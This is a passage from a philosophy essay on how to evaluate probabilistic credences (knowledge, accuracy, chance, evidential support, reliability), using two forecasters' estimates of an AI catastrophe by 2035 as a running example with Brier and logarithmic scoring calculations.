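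People can withdraw a claim about probability without accusing anyone of a mistake. In *Mighty Knowledge*, Beddor and Goldstein discuss a speaker who says a train might arrive by five o'clock and takes it back after hearing of a delay. One explanation is that she no longer wants her audience to give much credence to the train arriving by five, and Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin have found experimental support for this kind of explanation. People in 2036 might withdraw "Ana knew it was 20% likely" for a similar reason. That would clear Ana of blame, but it wouldn't restore the complete success that the knowledge view credited her with in 2026. Once the outcome is known, defenders of both views have to say that 20% was not the right number.

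Someone might object in 2036 that the catastrophe *was* 20% likely in 2026. That is a reasonable thing to say, but it seems to be a claim about the chances or the evidence in 2026, and Moss denies that Ana's credence was a belief about either.

### The coin that has already landed

The argument that only credences of 0 and 1 are ever true is most tempting when the outcome is already settled. In MacFarlane's version, someone has confirmed in every possible way that a coin is fair, and has tossed it but hasn't seen the result. The coin landed either heads or tails, and in neither case is it 50% likely to have landed heads, so it seems she can't know that heads is 50% likely. Moss replies that this confuses two readings of "or". It is certain that the coin landed heads or tails, but someone who hasn't looked has no reason to accept that either heads is certain or tails is certain.

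Moss's theory of "or" also explains why the argument is tempting. On that theory, "A or B" can be relative to a question, and a person believes it if she would believe A or believe B after learning any given answer to the question. MacFarlane's example is "Either the snow ploughs went out or it's likely that there were many accidents". A speaker who doesn't know whether the ploughs went out may not be confident of either half, but she would believe the first if she learned that they did and the second if she learned that they didn't. Similarly, someone can accept "it certainly landed heads or it certainly landed tails" relative to the question of how the coin landed, because either answer would make her certain. But this gives her no reason to give up her 50% now, because it only describes what she would think after learning the answer.

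MacFarlane doubts that words like "or" and "probably" depend on unspoken questions, partly because people have no natural way to state these questions. But he accepts Moss's reply to the coin argument, which relies only on the difference between the two readings.

Schimmelpfennig discusses another sceptical argument, about what a ticket holder can rule out. If Lucy knows that she has probably lost, she is in a position to know that she hasn't certainly won. But someone who has only the odds to go on can't rule out having won, so Lucy doesn't know that she has probably lost. Moss answers that people need to rule out only the alternatives that are relevant in context, and that in most ordinary contexts a winning ticket isn't one of them. Schimmelpfennig finds this hard to believe, since people who play lotteries are aware that they might win. Moss's answer would help Ana even less, because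 she can hardly estimate the probability of a catastrophe without considering that one may be coming.

### Expecting to be wrong later

MacFarlane thinks a problem remains even if the coin argument fails. Suppose someone knows that a coin is 50% likely to have landed heads. When she looks, she will become certain of heads or certain of tails, and surely she will then know how it landed. But either certainty contradicts what she knows now. Since nobody can know a falsehood, she has to conclude before looking that looking will lead her into error. Once she has looked, she will say that she didn't know the coin was 50% likely to have landed heads.

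Ana is in the same position. She expects to be certain by January 2036 whether the catastrophe happened. If she knows now that it is 20% likely, then by her current view both of the opinions she might have in 2036 are false, although she was counting on having the answer by then. The accuracy-first view avoids this difficulty because Ana expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 for her present credence and 0 for her 2036 credence, so she can regard her future self as better informed.

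Moss responds to such cases by saying that an opinion can be justified without being true. For example, a criminal with misleading evidence may be justified in thinking that James Bond is probably in London when he isn't. MacFarlane argues that this doesn't help with one's future self, because calling an opinion justified means saying that the person formed it in a way that could be expected to lead to the truth. On Ana's present view, the truth is that the catastrophe is 20% likely, and a person who waits to see what happens and then becomes certain will never believe that. So Ana would have to regard her future method as completely unreliable.

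He proposes instead that truth is relative to the person who assesses an opinion. Ana's certainty in 2036 will be false as she assesses it now, but true as she assesses it then. She can recognise this in advance, so she can see her future self as doing what believers ought to do. Moss rejects relative truth, but it explains why we credit Lucy with knowledge before the result and withdraw the credit afterwards. The drawback is that Ana's 20% may be a complete success as assessed in 2026 and a failure as assessed in 2036. Neither assessment is final, so the view doesn't settle whether her estimate was good.

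Schimmelpfennig, who also makes truth relative, reduces the awkwardness by separating whether an opinion was false from whether the evidence misled the person who held it. When Lucy wins, her opinion that she had probably lost was false, but nothing misled her, because losing was very likely before the draw. Alice's case is different. Her town council tells her in a letter that she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a free lottery, but 999 of the 1,000 balls are winners. The council lied to give people a nice surprise. If Alice concludes that she has probably lost, the letter has misled her, even if she happens to be the one loser.

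Schimmelpfennig measures Lucy's opinion against the chances just before the draw, because Lucy has no information about anything later. By that measure, it is false that she has certainly won, and she knows enough about the odds to show it. This is Schimmelpfennig's answer to the argument about what a ticket holder can rule out. Similarly, people in 2036 can agree that Ana's "20% likely" is false from their standpoint, and still investigate whether the evidence in 2026 misled her about the chance of catastrophe at the time.

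### Matching the chance

If being misled about the chances is what matters, it might be simpler to make chance the standard from the start. Alan Hájek proposes that agreement with objective chance is to a credence what truth is to a full belief. Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* describes Hájek's thought experiment, in which an event has a chance of 0.3. One person has a credence of 0.3 in it, another has a credence of 1, and the event occurs. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, the first person's is 0.49 and the second's is 0. If it is the squared distance from the chance, these penalties are reversed. Hájek thinks that, in a sense, the first person had the correct credence and the second did not.

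Carr adds two reasons for taking the idea seriously. First, some philosophers hold that claims about a chancy future are not yet true or false. If they are right, a credence about the future has no truth value to be close to, and the chance is the best available substitute. Second, the idea is plausible in cases like the handstand, where your chance of success equals your confidence that you will succeed. Any level of confidence would match the chance, and many people feel that any level is permissible there.

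Pettigrew considered and rejected this standard. In *Chance, Credence and Circles*, Cariani (2016) explains that Pettigrew regards chances as "information-losing summaries of the truths", and that a veritist has no reason to value a match with a summary over a match with the truths themselves. Pettigrew therefore keeps truth as the target and uses chances only to calculate expected accuracy. In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) likewise measures accuracy by closeness to the truth, and proposes a principle that requires chance to be a good guide to the world.

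Hájek's and Pettigrew's approaches rank credences in the same way. In the thought experiment, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a credence of 0.3 and 0.70 for a credence of 1. The difference, 0.49, is the squared distance between the second credence and the chance. Hájek and Pettigrew disagree only about what the first person achieved with a credence of 0.3. For Hájek it was exactly right, while for Pettigrew it was the best credence to have but still fell short of the ideal.

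The chance standard has trouble with settled facts. In an example from *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Amy calls the post office to find out whether her package came this morning. The receptionist looks at the driver's itinerary and says that it probably did, so Amy ought to become fairly confident. But Amy knows that because the morning is over, the chance that the package came is now 0 or 1, and no credence in between can match that chance.

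The chance at an earlier time, such as just before the driver set out, can be a better standard, but it isn't always the right one. Carr imagines an oracle who reveals that a fair coin will land heads at its next toss. The chance of heads is still 50%, but someone who trusts the oracle should be sure of heads. Carr therefore suggests comparing credences with a series of chances at different times.

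Ana's event is in the future, so its chance needn't be 0 or 1 yet. But some of what she is unsure about may already be settled, such as whether current training methods give AI systems the goals their developers intend. If that largely determines whether there will be a catastrophe, the chance could already be close to 0 or 1. Her 20% would then be far from the chance, even if it was the best response to all the evidence anyone could have obtained.

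### Matching the evidence

That problem disappears if a credence is right when it matches the evidential probability. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, argues that every credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition, which would make this standard very natural. If Ana's 20% is the thought that her evidence in 2026 supports the catastrophe to degree 0.2, that thought is true or false. Nothing that happens by 2036 can change what that evidence supported, so Ana could know that her thought is true, and nobody would have to withdraw the claim afterwards.

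But Amy's package raises a problem here too. Suppose Amy knows that the package came if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't done the calculation, so a credence of 50% seems reasonable. Yet her evidence already settles whether the package came, because the last digit follows by arithmetic. (The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, so this prime ends in 1.) Amy realises that the evidential probability is therefore 0 or 1, so her 50% credence can't be a belief that it is 0.5.

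Lennertz replies that Amy doesn't believe the evidential probability is 50%, but accepts it when deciding what to do. Similarly, someone working out where a water balloon will land may rely on Newton's laws without believing they are exactly true. He also describes a diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates the tip. Short of time, she accepts $50, though she is sure it is wrong. Lennertz leaves open whether this kind of acceptance counts as a credence.

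His reply may save the claim that credences are thoughts about evidence, but it weakens the standard. If Amy's acceptance is a credence, it is a thought she knows to be false, so it can be good only because it helps her decide sensibly. If it isn't a credence, she has no 50% credence to assess, although 50% seemed a very sensible credence for her to have. The standard works better if we ask only what someone with Amy's limited time and skill could reasonably conclude from the evidence, but then it no longer has the precision of a mathematical probability.

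Lennertz also acknowledges a doubt about whether evidential probabilities always exist. There may be no exact probability, given our evidence, that it rained in Rome on a particular day two thousand years ago. If so, there may be none for an AI catastrophe either. We could still criticize some estimates, since evidence too vague to separate 15% from 20% might rule out 97%.

### Criticising a forecast in advance

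A critic can't use actual accuracy to criticise Ana or Ben before 2036. The chance standard applies in principle, but nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe directly, so the critic has to estimate it from the evidence.

Critics can appeal to evidential support and expected accuracy at any time, and an argument about one is also an argument about the other. If Ana convinces Ben that their evidence supports a probability of 20%, she also shows him that he should expect an extra penalty of 0.0361 from staying at 1%. But their disagreement is about how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe.

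On the knowledge view, people can criticize a credence without agreeing on the right number. Even someone who thinks 1% is the right credence can say that Ben doesn't know it, because he would have held it whatever the evidence had been. Praising a credence is harder, because only someone who shares Ana's 20% can call it knowledge.

If 2035 ended without a catastrophe, Ben would have the better score, but that would not answer the criticism of him, because the score doesn't show how he arrived at his probability. Hindsight could still help us assess such criticism if we learned more than the outcome. For example, company records opened in 2036 might show that developers had faked the safety tests Ana relied on. We would then know that her evidence had misled her, whether or not the catastrophe happened.

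## Views that combine accuracy with knowledge

Moss asks people to maximise the expected accuracy of their credences and also to have credences that are knowledge, but she treats these as separate demands. Other philosophers connect accuracy and knowledge more closely. Some make a certain kind of accuracy a requirement for knowledge, and others use what a person knows to decide where to measure accuracy.

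### Accuracy that comes from skill

Jason Konek, in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, proposes two conditions that credences must meet to be knowledge, both adapted from Duncan Pritchard's account of full belief. The anti-luck condition is that the credences could not easily have been wildly inaccurate. The ability condition is that their accuracy results from the thinker's cognitive ability. Konek doesn't offer these as a definition of knowledge, so someone who agrees with Williamson that knowledge has no definition can still accept them.

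Usually a credence that meets one condition meets the other. If a forecaster's skill at reading polls makes her highly confident that a candidate will win, whole districts would have to switch parties for her to be badly wrong. But Konek describes two elections in which a credence meets only one of the conditions. In one, a gang plans to drug the coffee of the candidate's supporters on election morning, but its members slip on the ice and break the vials. The forecaster's credence is accurate because of her skill, though it could easily have been very inaccurate. In the other, the forecaster doesn't know how to read polls, but a benefactor who wants to build up her confidence monitors her predictions and pays voters to make them come true. She could not easily have been wrong, but her accuracy is not due to skill.

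Konek focuses on ability because no method of forming credences can protect a forecaster from gangs. Evidence isn't badly misleading in normal conditions, so a forecaster who reasons skilfully will usually be safe as well.

Konek holds that a person reasons skilfully to the extent that her evidence, rather than hunches or other extraneous factors, explains how accurate or inaccurate her credences turn out to be. He doesn't equate skill with a high rate of success. Suppose a patient has locked herself in her flat and a doctor can only talk to her through the door. The doctor will spread her credence over several illnesses, most of which the patient doesn't have. Her credences will be fairly inaccurate, though any good doctor would have much the same ones.

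On this definition, the less accurate of two credences can show more skill. Two doctors, Betsy and Jim, see a man with chest pain. They have the same evidence, which doesn't favour any diagnosis, but Jim has a hunch that the man is hyperventilating. His hunch isn't based on a subtle sign that Betsy missed, since he would then have more evidence than she does.

To illustrate the hunch with invented numbers, suppose the only possible causes are hyperventilation and a heart attack. Betsy gives each 50%, while Jim gives hyperventilation 95%. A test that identifies the right cause 80% of the time then indicates hyperventilation, so Betsy's credence in it rises to 80% and Jim's to 98.7%. The man was hyperventilating, so Betsy gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 and Jim gets 0.0002.

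To find out what explains Jim's better score, we can work out the penalty each doctor should have expected before the test, depending on the true cause:

| True cause | Betsy | Jim |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperventilation | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Heart attack | 0.16 | 0.741 |

Betsy's expected penalty is the same for both causes, so it depends only on how good the test is. Jim's is more than a hundred times higher if his hunch is wrong than if it is right. Konek argues that a past fact helps explain a later result only if it helps explain why that result had the chance it had. Whether Jim's hunch was correct greatly affected his chance of ending up accurate, so it is a large part of why he was accurate. Ben will be in a similar position if there is no AI catastrophe, because his good score will be due more to his embarrassment than to his evidence.

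A veritist can criticise Jim too. The evidence supported both diagnoses equally, and averaging over them gives Jim an expected penalty of about 0.37, compared with Betsy's 0.16. So this case doesn't show that we need the ability condition in addition to expected accuracy, but it does give a reason to care about ability even when the final score is excellent. Konek uses the same reason to choose between starting points that accuracy doesn't rank.

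### Choosing a prior

A prior is a person's credence function before new evidence comes in. Under Konek's maximum sensitivity principle, she should consider only priors that obey the probability axioms, match any chances she knows and fit the evidence she already has. For each of these priors, she calculates her expected inaccuracy after the experiment under each hypothesis. She should then choose the prior with the smallest gap between its highest and lowest figures.

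Under the better-known maximum entropy principle, she should instead choose the prior closest to uniform that her evidence allows. If she has no evidence, she should give every hypothesis the same credence. Both principles lead to 50% for each of Betsy's two diagnoses, but they can lead to different priors for a coin of unknown bias.

Konek scores a person's credences about all the possible biases together. In a simpler version, which he uses in an appendix, we score only her estimate of the coin's chance of heads, by its squared distance from the real chance. Someone tosses the coin 16 times and gets k heads. If she started with a uniform prior, her estimate will be (k + 1)/18, as if she had added one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to her results. Adding two of each would give (k + 2)/20. A person with a strong hunch that the coin favours heads might add ten heads and four tails,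 which gives (k + 10)/30. The expected squared distances are:

| Real chance of heads | Hunch, (k + 10)/30 | Uniform, (k + 1)/18 | Two of each, (k + 2)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

The last column is constant because the expected squared distance has two parts that add up to 4/400 whatever the real chance x is. Random variation in the number of heads contributes 16x(1 − x)/400, and the imaginary tosses contribute (2 − 4x)²/400 by pulling the estimate towards one half. On this measure, the prior with two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails satisfies the maximum sensitivity principle perfectly.

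That prior gives less credence to extreme biases than to moderate ones. Konek explains that a coin that nearly always lands heads will soon produce striking evidence of its bias, so the hypothesis of such a bias needs less initial credence to have the same chance of being discovered as a moderate one. He calls this giving hypotheses equal consideration, as opposed to the equal treatment they get from a uniform prior.

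Being skillful in Konek's sense can mean giving up some accuracy. Someone with the uniform prior assigns her own estimate an expected penalty of 3/324, or about 0.0093, and the maximum sensitivity estimate an expected penalty of 0.01. She would therefore expect to lose a little accuracy by switching, as strict propriety implies. If she cares only about expected accuracy, she has no reason to follow Konek's principle. She might have one if she were especially worried about the worst case, and she does have one if she wants her credence to be knowledge and Konek is right about what knowledge requires.

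The right prior also depends on how many tosses she plans. In the simple version, the number of imaginary heads is half the square root of the number of planned tosses, and the number of imaginary tails is the same. That makes two of each for 16 tosses and five of each for 100. If two people have both seen five heads in a row, the one who planned 16 tosses gives the next toss a 7/9 (78%) chance of heads, while the one who planned 100 gives it 10/15 (67%).

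This seems to violate the likelihood principle, which many statisticians accept. It implies that the meaning of the evidence doesn't depend on when the experimenter planned to stop. Konek replies that the five heads mean the same thing for both people, but that a prior must also contain a good strategy for using the data still to come, just as the best way for a Mars lander to use its first fuel depends on how much it carries. This explains why the strategies differ. But 78% and 67% are also the two people's present opinions about the same coin, and it is odd for their plans to justify the difference.

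The principle also recommends a different prior if the person thinks about the square root of the coin's bias instead of the bias, a problem it shares with the maximum entropy principle. Konek answers that the bias is the right quantity because a rational person's credence in heads equals her best estimate of the chance of heads, and the square root has no such connection.

Konek's method requires a list of hypotheses, a list of possible results and the chance of each result under each hypothesis. It works well when an experiment consists of a fixed number of identical, independent trials, as many drug trials do. He doesn't see how to extend it to fields such as geology and palaeontology, where evidence doesn't come from repeated trials, or to cases in which nobody can list the possible results. Ana's question about AI has both features. He also leaves open whether his results hold for other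 scoring rules and whether imprecise priors might sometimes be better.

The ability condition may be too strict. Its final form requires a person's evidence to explain the accuracy of her credences "to the greatest degree possible". Taken literally, this means someone with a uniform prior could toss a coin a thousand times and still not know how likely heads is, although her estimate would be within two percentage points of the one Konek recommends. Pritchard requires only that ability deserve a significant part of the credit for a true belief. Under that weaker requirement, Betsy can have knowledge without the best possible prior, and Jim probably can't.

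### Reliability across similar situations

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. Jeffrey Dunn, Weng Hong Tang and Pettigrew have each suggested how to extend this idea to credences. Beddor claims in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that all their proposals allow a person's credences to be fully justified even if they violate Bayesian norms such as the probability axioms. His own proposal tries to keep both the norms and the reliabilist idea.

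Beddor scores accuracy so that higher is better, for example as 1 minus the Brier penalty. The reliability of a credence c in a proposition p, across a set D of situations, is its average accuracy in those situations:

R(c, p, D) = (1/|D|) × the sum of c's accuracy about p in each situation in D.

A prior credence is justified only if its reliability is high enough across the situations relevantly similar to the actual one. Beddor suggests that "high enough" means as high as the person can achieve on that topic.

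If p is true in a fraction f of the situations, the most reliable credence in p is f, for the same reason that the best confidence that a toadstool is unwholesome equals the proportion of toadstools that are. If AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2035 in 20% of the situations relevantly similar to ours, Ana's credence of 20% has a reliability of 0.84 and Ben's credence of 1% has about 0.80. If no catastrophe happened, a reliabilist could still say in 2036 that Ana's credence was more reliable, even though Ben's was more accurate.

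But the comparison depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. Beddor mentions two options: possible worlds close to the actual one, and worlds where conditions are normal for the person's ways of forming opinions. The first option has the same drawback as matching the chance. If current training methods already largely settle the outcome, that outcome will be the same in nearly all the close worlds, and Ana's 20% will do badly however well she reasoned.

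Reliability explains what is wrong with some credences that obey the probability axioms. Beddor's character Ira is certain, before he has any evidence, that the moon is made of green cheese. His credences obey the axioms, and he expects them to be perfectly accurate about the moon. But they are as unreliable as they could be, because the moon isn't made of cheese in any situation much like ours. Having one reliable credence doesn't guarantee that a person's credences obey the axioms together. Someone could give 100% to a proposition that is true in every relevant situation and 10% to its negation. The first credence is perfectly reliable, but the second could be more reliable. Beddor shows that if the scoring rule is strictly proper, the set of credences that is most reliable as a whole always obeys the axioms.

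He scores the process by which a person forms a credence after getting evidence, instead of the credence itself. In one example, it rains in half of the relevant situations, and looking out of the window gives the right answer 90% of the time. A person who sees rain and moves from 50% to 90% has surely improved. But a fixed credence of 90% across all the situations, wet and dry, has an average accuracy of only 0.59, while a fixed 50% has 0.75. Looking and then adopting 90% or 10% scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91. Scoring the process also distinguishes between two detectives who have the same evidence and agree that the butler is guilty, one after studying the evidence and the other after tossing a coin.

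Conditionalization does well on this test only if the prior is good. If a person's prior is the most reliable one, conditionalizing on it is normally the most reliable way to update, among processes that respond to the same evidence in the same way. Beddor gets this result from Greaves and Wallace's proof by replacing the person's own expectations with the actual proportions. If Ira expects nature's patterns to reverse, conditionalizing makes his credences less accurate. He would do better to update someone else's prior, but his own view gives him no reason to think so.

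The problem of the deceived thinker has the same source. Gwen lives in a world that is roughly the way it appears. A man has all the same experiences and opinions, but an evil demon makes appearances misleading in his world and in every world close to it. If we measure reliability in close worlds, Gwen's credences are justified and his are not, although he reasons exactly as she does. One reply is that his credences are unjustified but he isn't to blame. Another is that we should measure reliability in normal conditions, which don't include demons. Beddor doesn't choose between these replies.

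The appeal to normal conditions also handles the case in which a kindly demon makes Ira's absurd opinions accurate in every nearby world, as the benefactor does for the incompetent forecaster. But it is hard to say which conditions are normal for predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology.

Beddor's theory should appeal to veritists, since accuracy is the only value it uses. Like Moss's account of knowledge, it depends on how things could have gone, but he offers it as a theory of justification and doesn't claim that a reliable credence is knowledge. He could call the biology teacher's reliance on the faulty printer unjustified but, like other veritists, he would need a value besides accuracy to say that her lucky credence was worth less.

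### Accuracy over the worlds that knowledge leaves open

To work out the expected accuracy of a credence, we have to decide which possible worlds to include. If we included every world that is possible in the broadest sense, people who had never heard of chemistry would have to be certain that water is H₂O, because there is no possible world in which it isn't. Leitgeb and Pettigrew avoid this by including exactly the worlds that are epistemically possible for the person. Siscoe (2022), in *Credal accuracy and knowledge*, points out that, on the standard account, those are the worlds compatible with what that person knows. Knowledge would then help determine which credences are rational.

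Siscoe raises two problems for this combination. One involves a friend who regularly reports hockey scores and has always been right. Today he reports one score correctly and gets another wrong. The listener comes to know only the correct score, although she has equally good evidence for both reports and ought to be equally confident in them.

The proposal treats the two reports differently even if her credence in each is 0.95. She knows the first score, so the calculation includes only worlds in which that report is true. The expected Brier penalty for a credence q is then 0.95(1 − q)², which is lowest when q is 1. The second report is false, so the calculation also includes worlds in which it is false. The expected penalty is then 0.95(1 − q)² + 0.05q², which is lowest when q is 0.95. Under the proposal, she should therefore be certain of the first report but not the second, though she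 cannot tell which is wrong.

The other problem is that these views don't make norms for credences the most basic ones, though many accuracy-first philosophers think that norms for credences are more basic than norms for full beliefs. If knowledge is justified true belief plus some further condition, we need to know which beliefs are justified before we can say which worlds are open, and so which credences are rational. If knowledge comes first, as Williamson holds, norms for beliefs and norms for credences both depend on it.

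Siscoe's argument is about the order of norms and doesn't directly refute veritism. A gold prospector has to use what she knows about rocks to decide where to dig, even though gold may be all she wants. Similarly, what a person knows could determine which worlds to consider even if accuracy were the only epistemic value. The argument does count against the further claim that every norm for credences follows from the value of accuracy. If only knowledge may exclude a world, that rule needs a separate defence, because the value of accuracy doesn't explain it, just as it doesn't explain Pettigrew's principle about chances.

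A defender might try ordering the steps in time, starting from priors that presuppose no knowledge of the world. Yesterday's rational credences could help justify today's beliefs, some of which are knowledge, and today's knowledge could then limit the worlds we use to assess today's credences. But a justified belief can be false, or true only by luck, so rational credences alone never determine what a person knows, and the hockey scores would still differ.

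Moss's view doesn't easily solve the problem either. Siscoe notes that if the relevant knowledge consists of credences, we still have to explain what made those credences rational. The two theories also use knowledge differently. If Ana knows that the catastrophe is 20% likely, her knowledge excludes probability functions that give it any other number, but it doesn't exclude any worlds, with or without the catastrophe. A calculation that uses knowledge only to remove worlds would therefore give the same result whether or not she knew this.

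The simplest way to avoid the problem is to stop using knowledge. Pettigrew has since proposed including every world that a person's own thinking hasn't yet ruled out, and Siscoe accepts that something of this kind might work. Both hockey reports would then get 95%. But a person could rule out worlds because of a nightmare, an objection much like Meacham's to counting every certainty as evidence. Answering this objection requires some notion of good evidence, even if not of knowledge.

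### Knowledge as the value that belief pursues

A view can also keep the accuracy-first style of calculation but change the value it uses. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* describes how veritists apply the usual version to full beliefs. If a true belief is again worth R, a false one −W and suspending judgement 0, believing a proposition with probability P has an expected value of P × R − (1 − P) × W, which is positive when P exceeds W/(R + W). If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe whatever is more than 75% likely.

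In *What is rational belief?*, Dutant and Littlejohn (2023) replace truth with knowledge. On their view, Gnosticism, a belief is desirable if it is knowledge and undesirable if it isn't, and suspending judgement falls in between. So P becomes the probability that the person would know the proposition. They use the same decision-theoretic rule as veritists, maximising expected value, and conclude that it is rational to believe something if and only if it is sufficiently likely, given one's information, that one can know it.

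The change matters when a belief is very likely to be true but can't be knowledge. If 399 of the 400 rabbits in a cage have spots, and one of the 400 knocks over the food bowl unseen, the probability that it has spots is 99.75%. Nobody can know that it does from the numbers alone, so Dutant and Littlejohn say that we shouldn't believe it outright. They say the same about believing that a particular prisoner attacked a guard when all we know is that he was one of 100 prisoners in the yard and 99 of them did.

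In another case, you answer 200 varied quiz questions, and the quizmaster tells you that you knew all the answers except one. Each answer has a 99.5% probability of being something you know. Dutant and Littlejohn think you may keep believing all of them and also believe that one is wrong, even though these beliefs can't all be true. Each answer is slightly less likely to be true than the claim that the guilty rabbit had spots, but far more likely to be knowledge. A veritist with a single threshold can't accept the quiz answers while rejecting the claim about the rabbit.

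Probability is only a guide here, so a person can follow it and fail to gain knowledge, or have knowledge even when the probability that she has it is low. Dutant and Littlejohn use Williamson's example of an unmarked clock whose minute hand has 60 possible positions. When the hand is at two minutes past, a person who looks at it can know only that it is somewhere from one to three. If it were at one or three, she could know only a different range, so she would not know this one. If the three positions are equally likely given what she knows, the probability that she knows the hand is between one and three is only one third, even though she does know it.

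In *On what we should believe*, Littlejohn compares this gap with one in ethics. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. Blocking the shaft they are in would save all ten, blocking the other would save none, and partly blocking both would save nine. Someone who doesn't know where the miners are should partly block both, though in another sense she ought to block the shaft they are in. Similarly, a person may be right to believe something that turns out not to be knowledge.

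Littlejohn has doubts about treating knowledge as a good to maximise. He reports that Dutant and Branden Fitelson develop the idea that way, but he prefers to start from two norms, that you should believe what you are in a position to know and that you shouldn't believe what you aren't. His reason resembles Berker's objection about accuracy, that gains on one proposition don't justify a bad belief about another.

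### Whether this gives credences an aim

Dutant and Littlejohn's theory is about full belief and places few constraints on credences. They accept that we may be almost certain of the prisoner's guilt and object only to believing it outright. They also suggest that belief, unlike credence, ends curiosity, so evidence that shouldn't satisfy our curiosity can justify high confidence without justifying belief. Someone could combine their view with veritism about credences, holding that beliefs aim at knowledge and credences aim at accuracy. Ana's 80% confidence that there will be no catastrophe might then be an excellent credence, even if it would be wrong for her to believe it outright.

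That division of labour avoids much of the conflict between the two aims, but Moss wouldn't accept it, because she thinks some credences are knowledge too. We could try to extend the rule to them by saying that Ana should have a credence of 20% if and only if it is sufficiently likely that this credence would be knowledge. The probability in this rule has to be the one that her information supports. If it were another of her credences that had to pass the same test, she would need a third credence to test the second, and so on.

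Like the knowledge norm, the extended rule may allow Ana only a range. She might think it 90% likely that she can know the probability is between 5% and 40%, but only 5% likely that she can know it is exactly 20%. If the threshold is 75%, the rule lets her accept the range but not the exact number.

Suspending judgement is also less straightforward for credences. Someone who gives up a full belief can have no belief at all, which the theory gives a value of 0. If Ana gives up her credence of 20%, she will normally end up with another number or a range, which also needs a value. That value can't be the same for every credence that falls short of knowledge, or 20% would be as bad as 97% when the right figure was 21%. So the theory again needs a measure of closeness, either to the truth or to the probability that the evidence supports.

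## What scores can and cannot show about estimates of AI catastrophe

If 2035 ends without a catastrophe, Ben will have the better score. But that single outcome is very weak evidence that 1% was the better estimate in 2026.

### How much one outcome can show

We can treat the two credences as rival hypotheses about how likely the catastrophe was on the evidence available in 2026. A quiet outcome had a probability of 0.99 if Ben's 1% was right, and 0.80 if Ana's 20% was right. The ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly the outcome favours Ben, and it is only about 1.24 to 1. Someone who initially found the two hypotheses equally plausible, and considered no others, should then be about 55% confident in Ben's number. A catastrophe would favour Ana by 0.20/0.01, or 20 to 1, and the same person should then be about 95% confident in her number.

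So Ben can build up a lead only slowly. Suppose Ana gives each of many independent possible catastrophes a 20% chance and Ben gives each 1%. If one happens, that evidence favours Ana by 20 to 1. Fifteen would have to fail to happen to outweigh it, because the evidence favours Ben by 19.8 to 1 after fourteen and by 24.4 to 1 after fifteen. The gap between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the ratio by which the evidence favours one over the other. On the Brier score, nine would be enough to make up for one catastrophe, but gaps in Brier scores don't measure the strength of evidence.

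In fact there will be only one outcome. Scoring Ana and Ben every year wouldn't help. If each of them spreads the risk evenly, Ana gives about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe in any one year and Ben about 0.11%. Each quiet year then favours Ben by about 1.02 to 1, and over nine quiet years these ratios multiply to the same 1.24.

We can learn much more from questions about the steps on the way to a catastrophe. In an earlier example, Ana and Ben agreed that superintelligence would bring a 40% chance of catastrophe, but Ana gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and Ben gave it 2.5%. If it arrives by then and no catastrophe follows, Ben will still score better on the original question. But Ana gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and Ben gave it 1.5%, so the evidence will favour her view of the world over his by 20 to 1.

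### Missing scorers and warnings that work

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to record that Ana was closer to the truth. That need not matter to a veritist, since Ana's credence would be just as accurate if nobody scored it. But forecasters who care about prizes or reputation have a reason to understate their credences. If they can be scored only when there is no catastrophe, someone with credence p who reports q expects a Brier penalty of (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 0 whatever p is. Even if all forecasters are sincere, anyone alive to compare their forecasts of extinction will find that the lowest ones scored best.

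A warning can also score badly because people listened to it. Suppose 20% was the right figure for the policies in force when Ana published it, and governments respond with measures that cut the probability to 2%. Without the measures, her 20% had an expected Brier penalty of 0.16, against 0.196 for Ben's 1%. With them, the expected penalties are about 0.052 for hers and 0.020 for his, so Ana will probably score worse than Ben because of a warning that may have saved a great many lives.

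She could protect herself by saying "20% if governments adopt no new measures". If they do adopt some, nobody scores that forecast, which is fairer to her but leaves no evidence about whether she was right. The condition also has to be clear. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AI with asteroids. We can ask how likely an impact is if nobody tries to divert the asteroid. But companies make AI systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful, so it is hard to say what "no mitigation" would mean. A forecaster can still give one probability if a particular law passes and another if it doesn't, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. The difference between those two probabilities is the estimated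 effect of the law, but only one of them will ever be scored.

### Small probabilities and the choice of score

Many estimates of extinction are lower than Ben's. Suppose Fay gives the catastrophe 0.1%, a tenth of his figure.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ben (1%), Brier | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| Fay (0.1%), Brier | 0.9980 | 0.000001 |
| Ben (1%), logarithmic | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| Fay (0.1%), logarithmic | 6.908 | 0.001 |

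Even if the catastrophe happens, the Brier score hardly separates them, while the logarithmic score puts them 2.3 apart. The same contrast appears in expected scores. If the probability is 1%, Fay's mistake adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to her expected Brier penalty, exactly as much as saying 50% when the probability is 50.9%. On the logarithmic score, Fay's mistake adds about 87 times as much to the expected penalty as the other mistake does.

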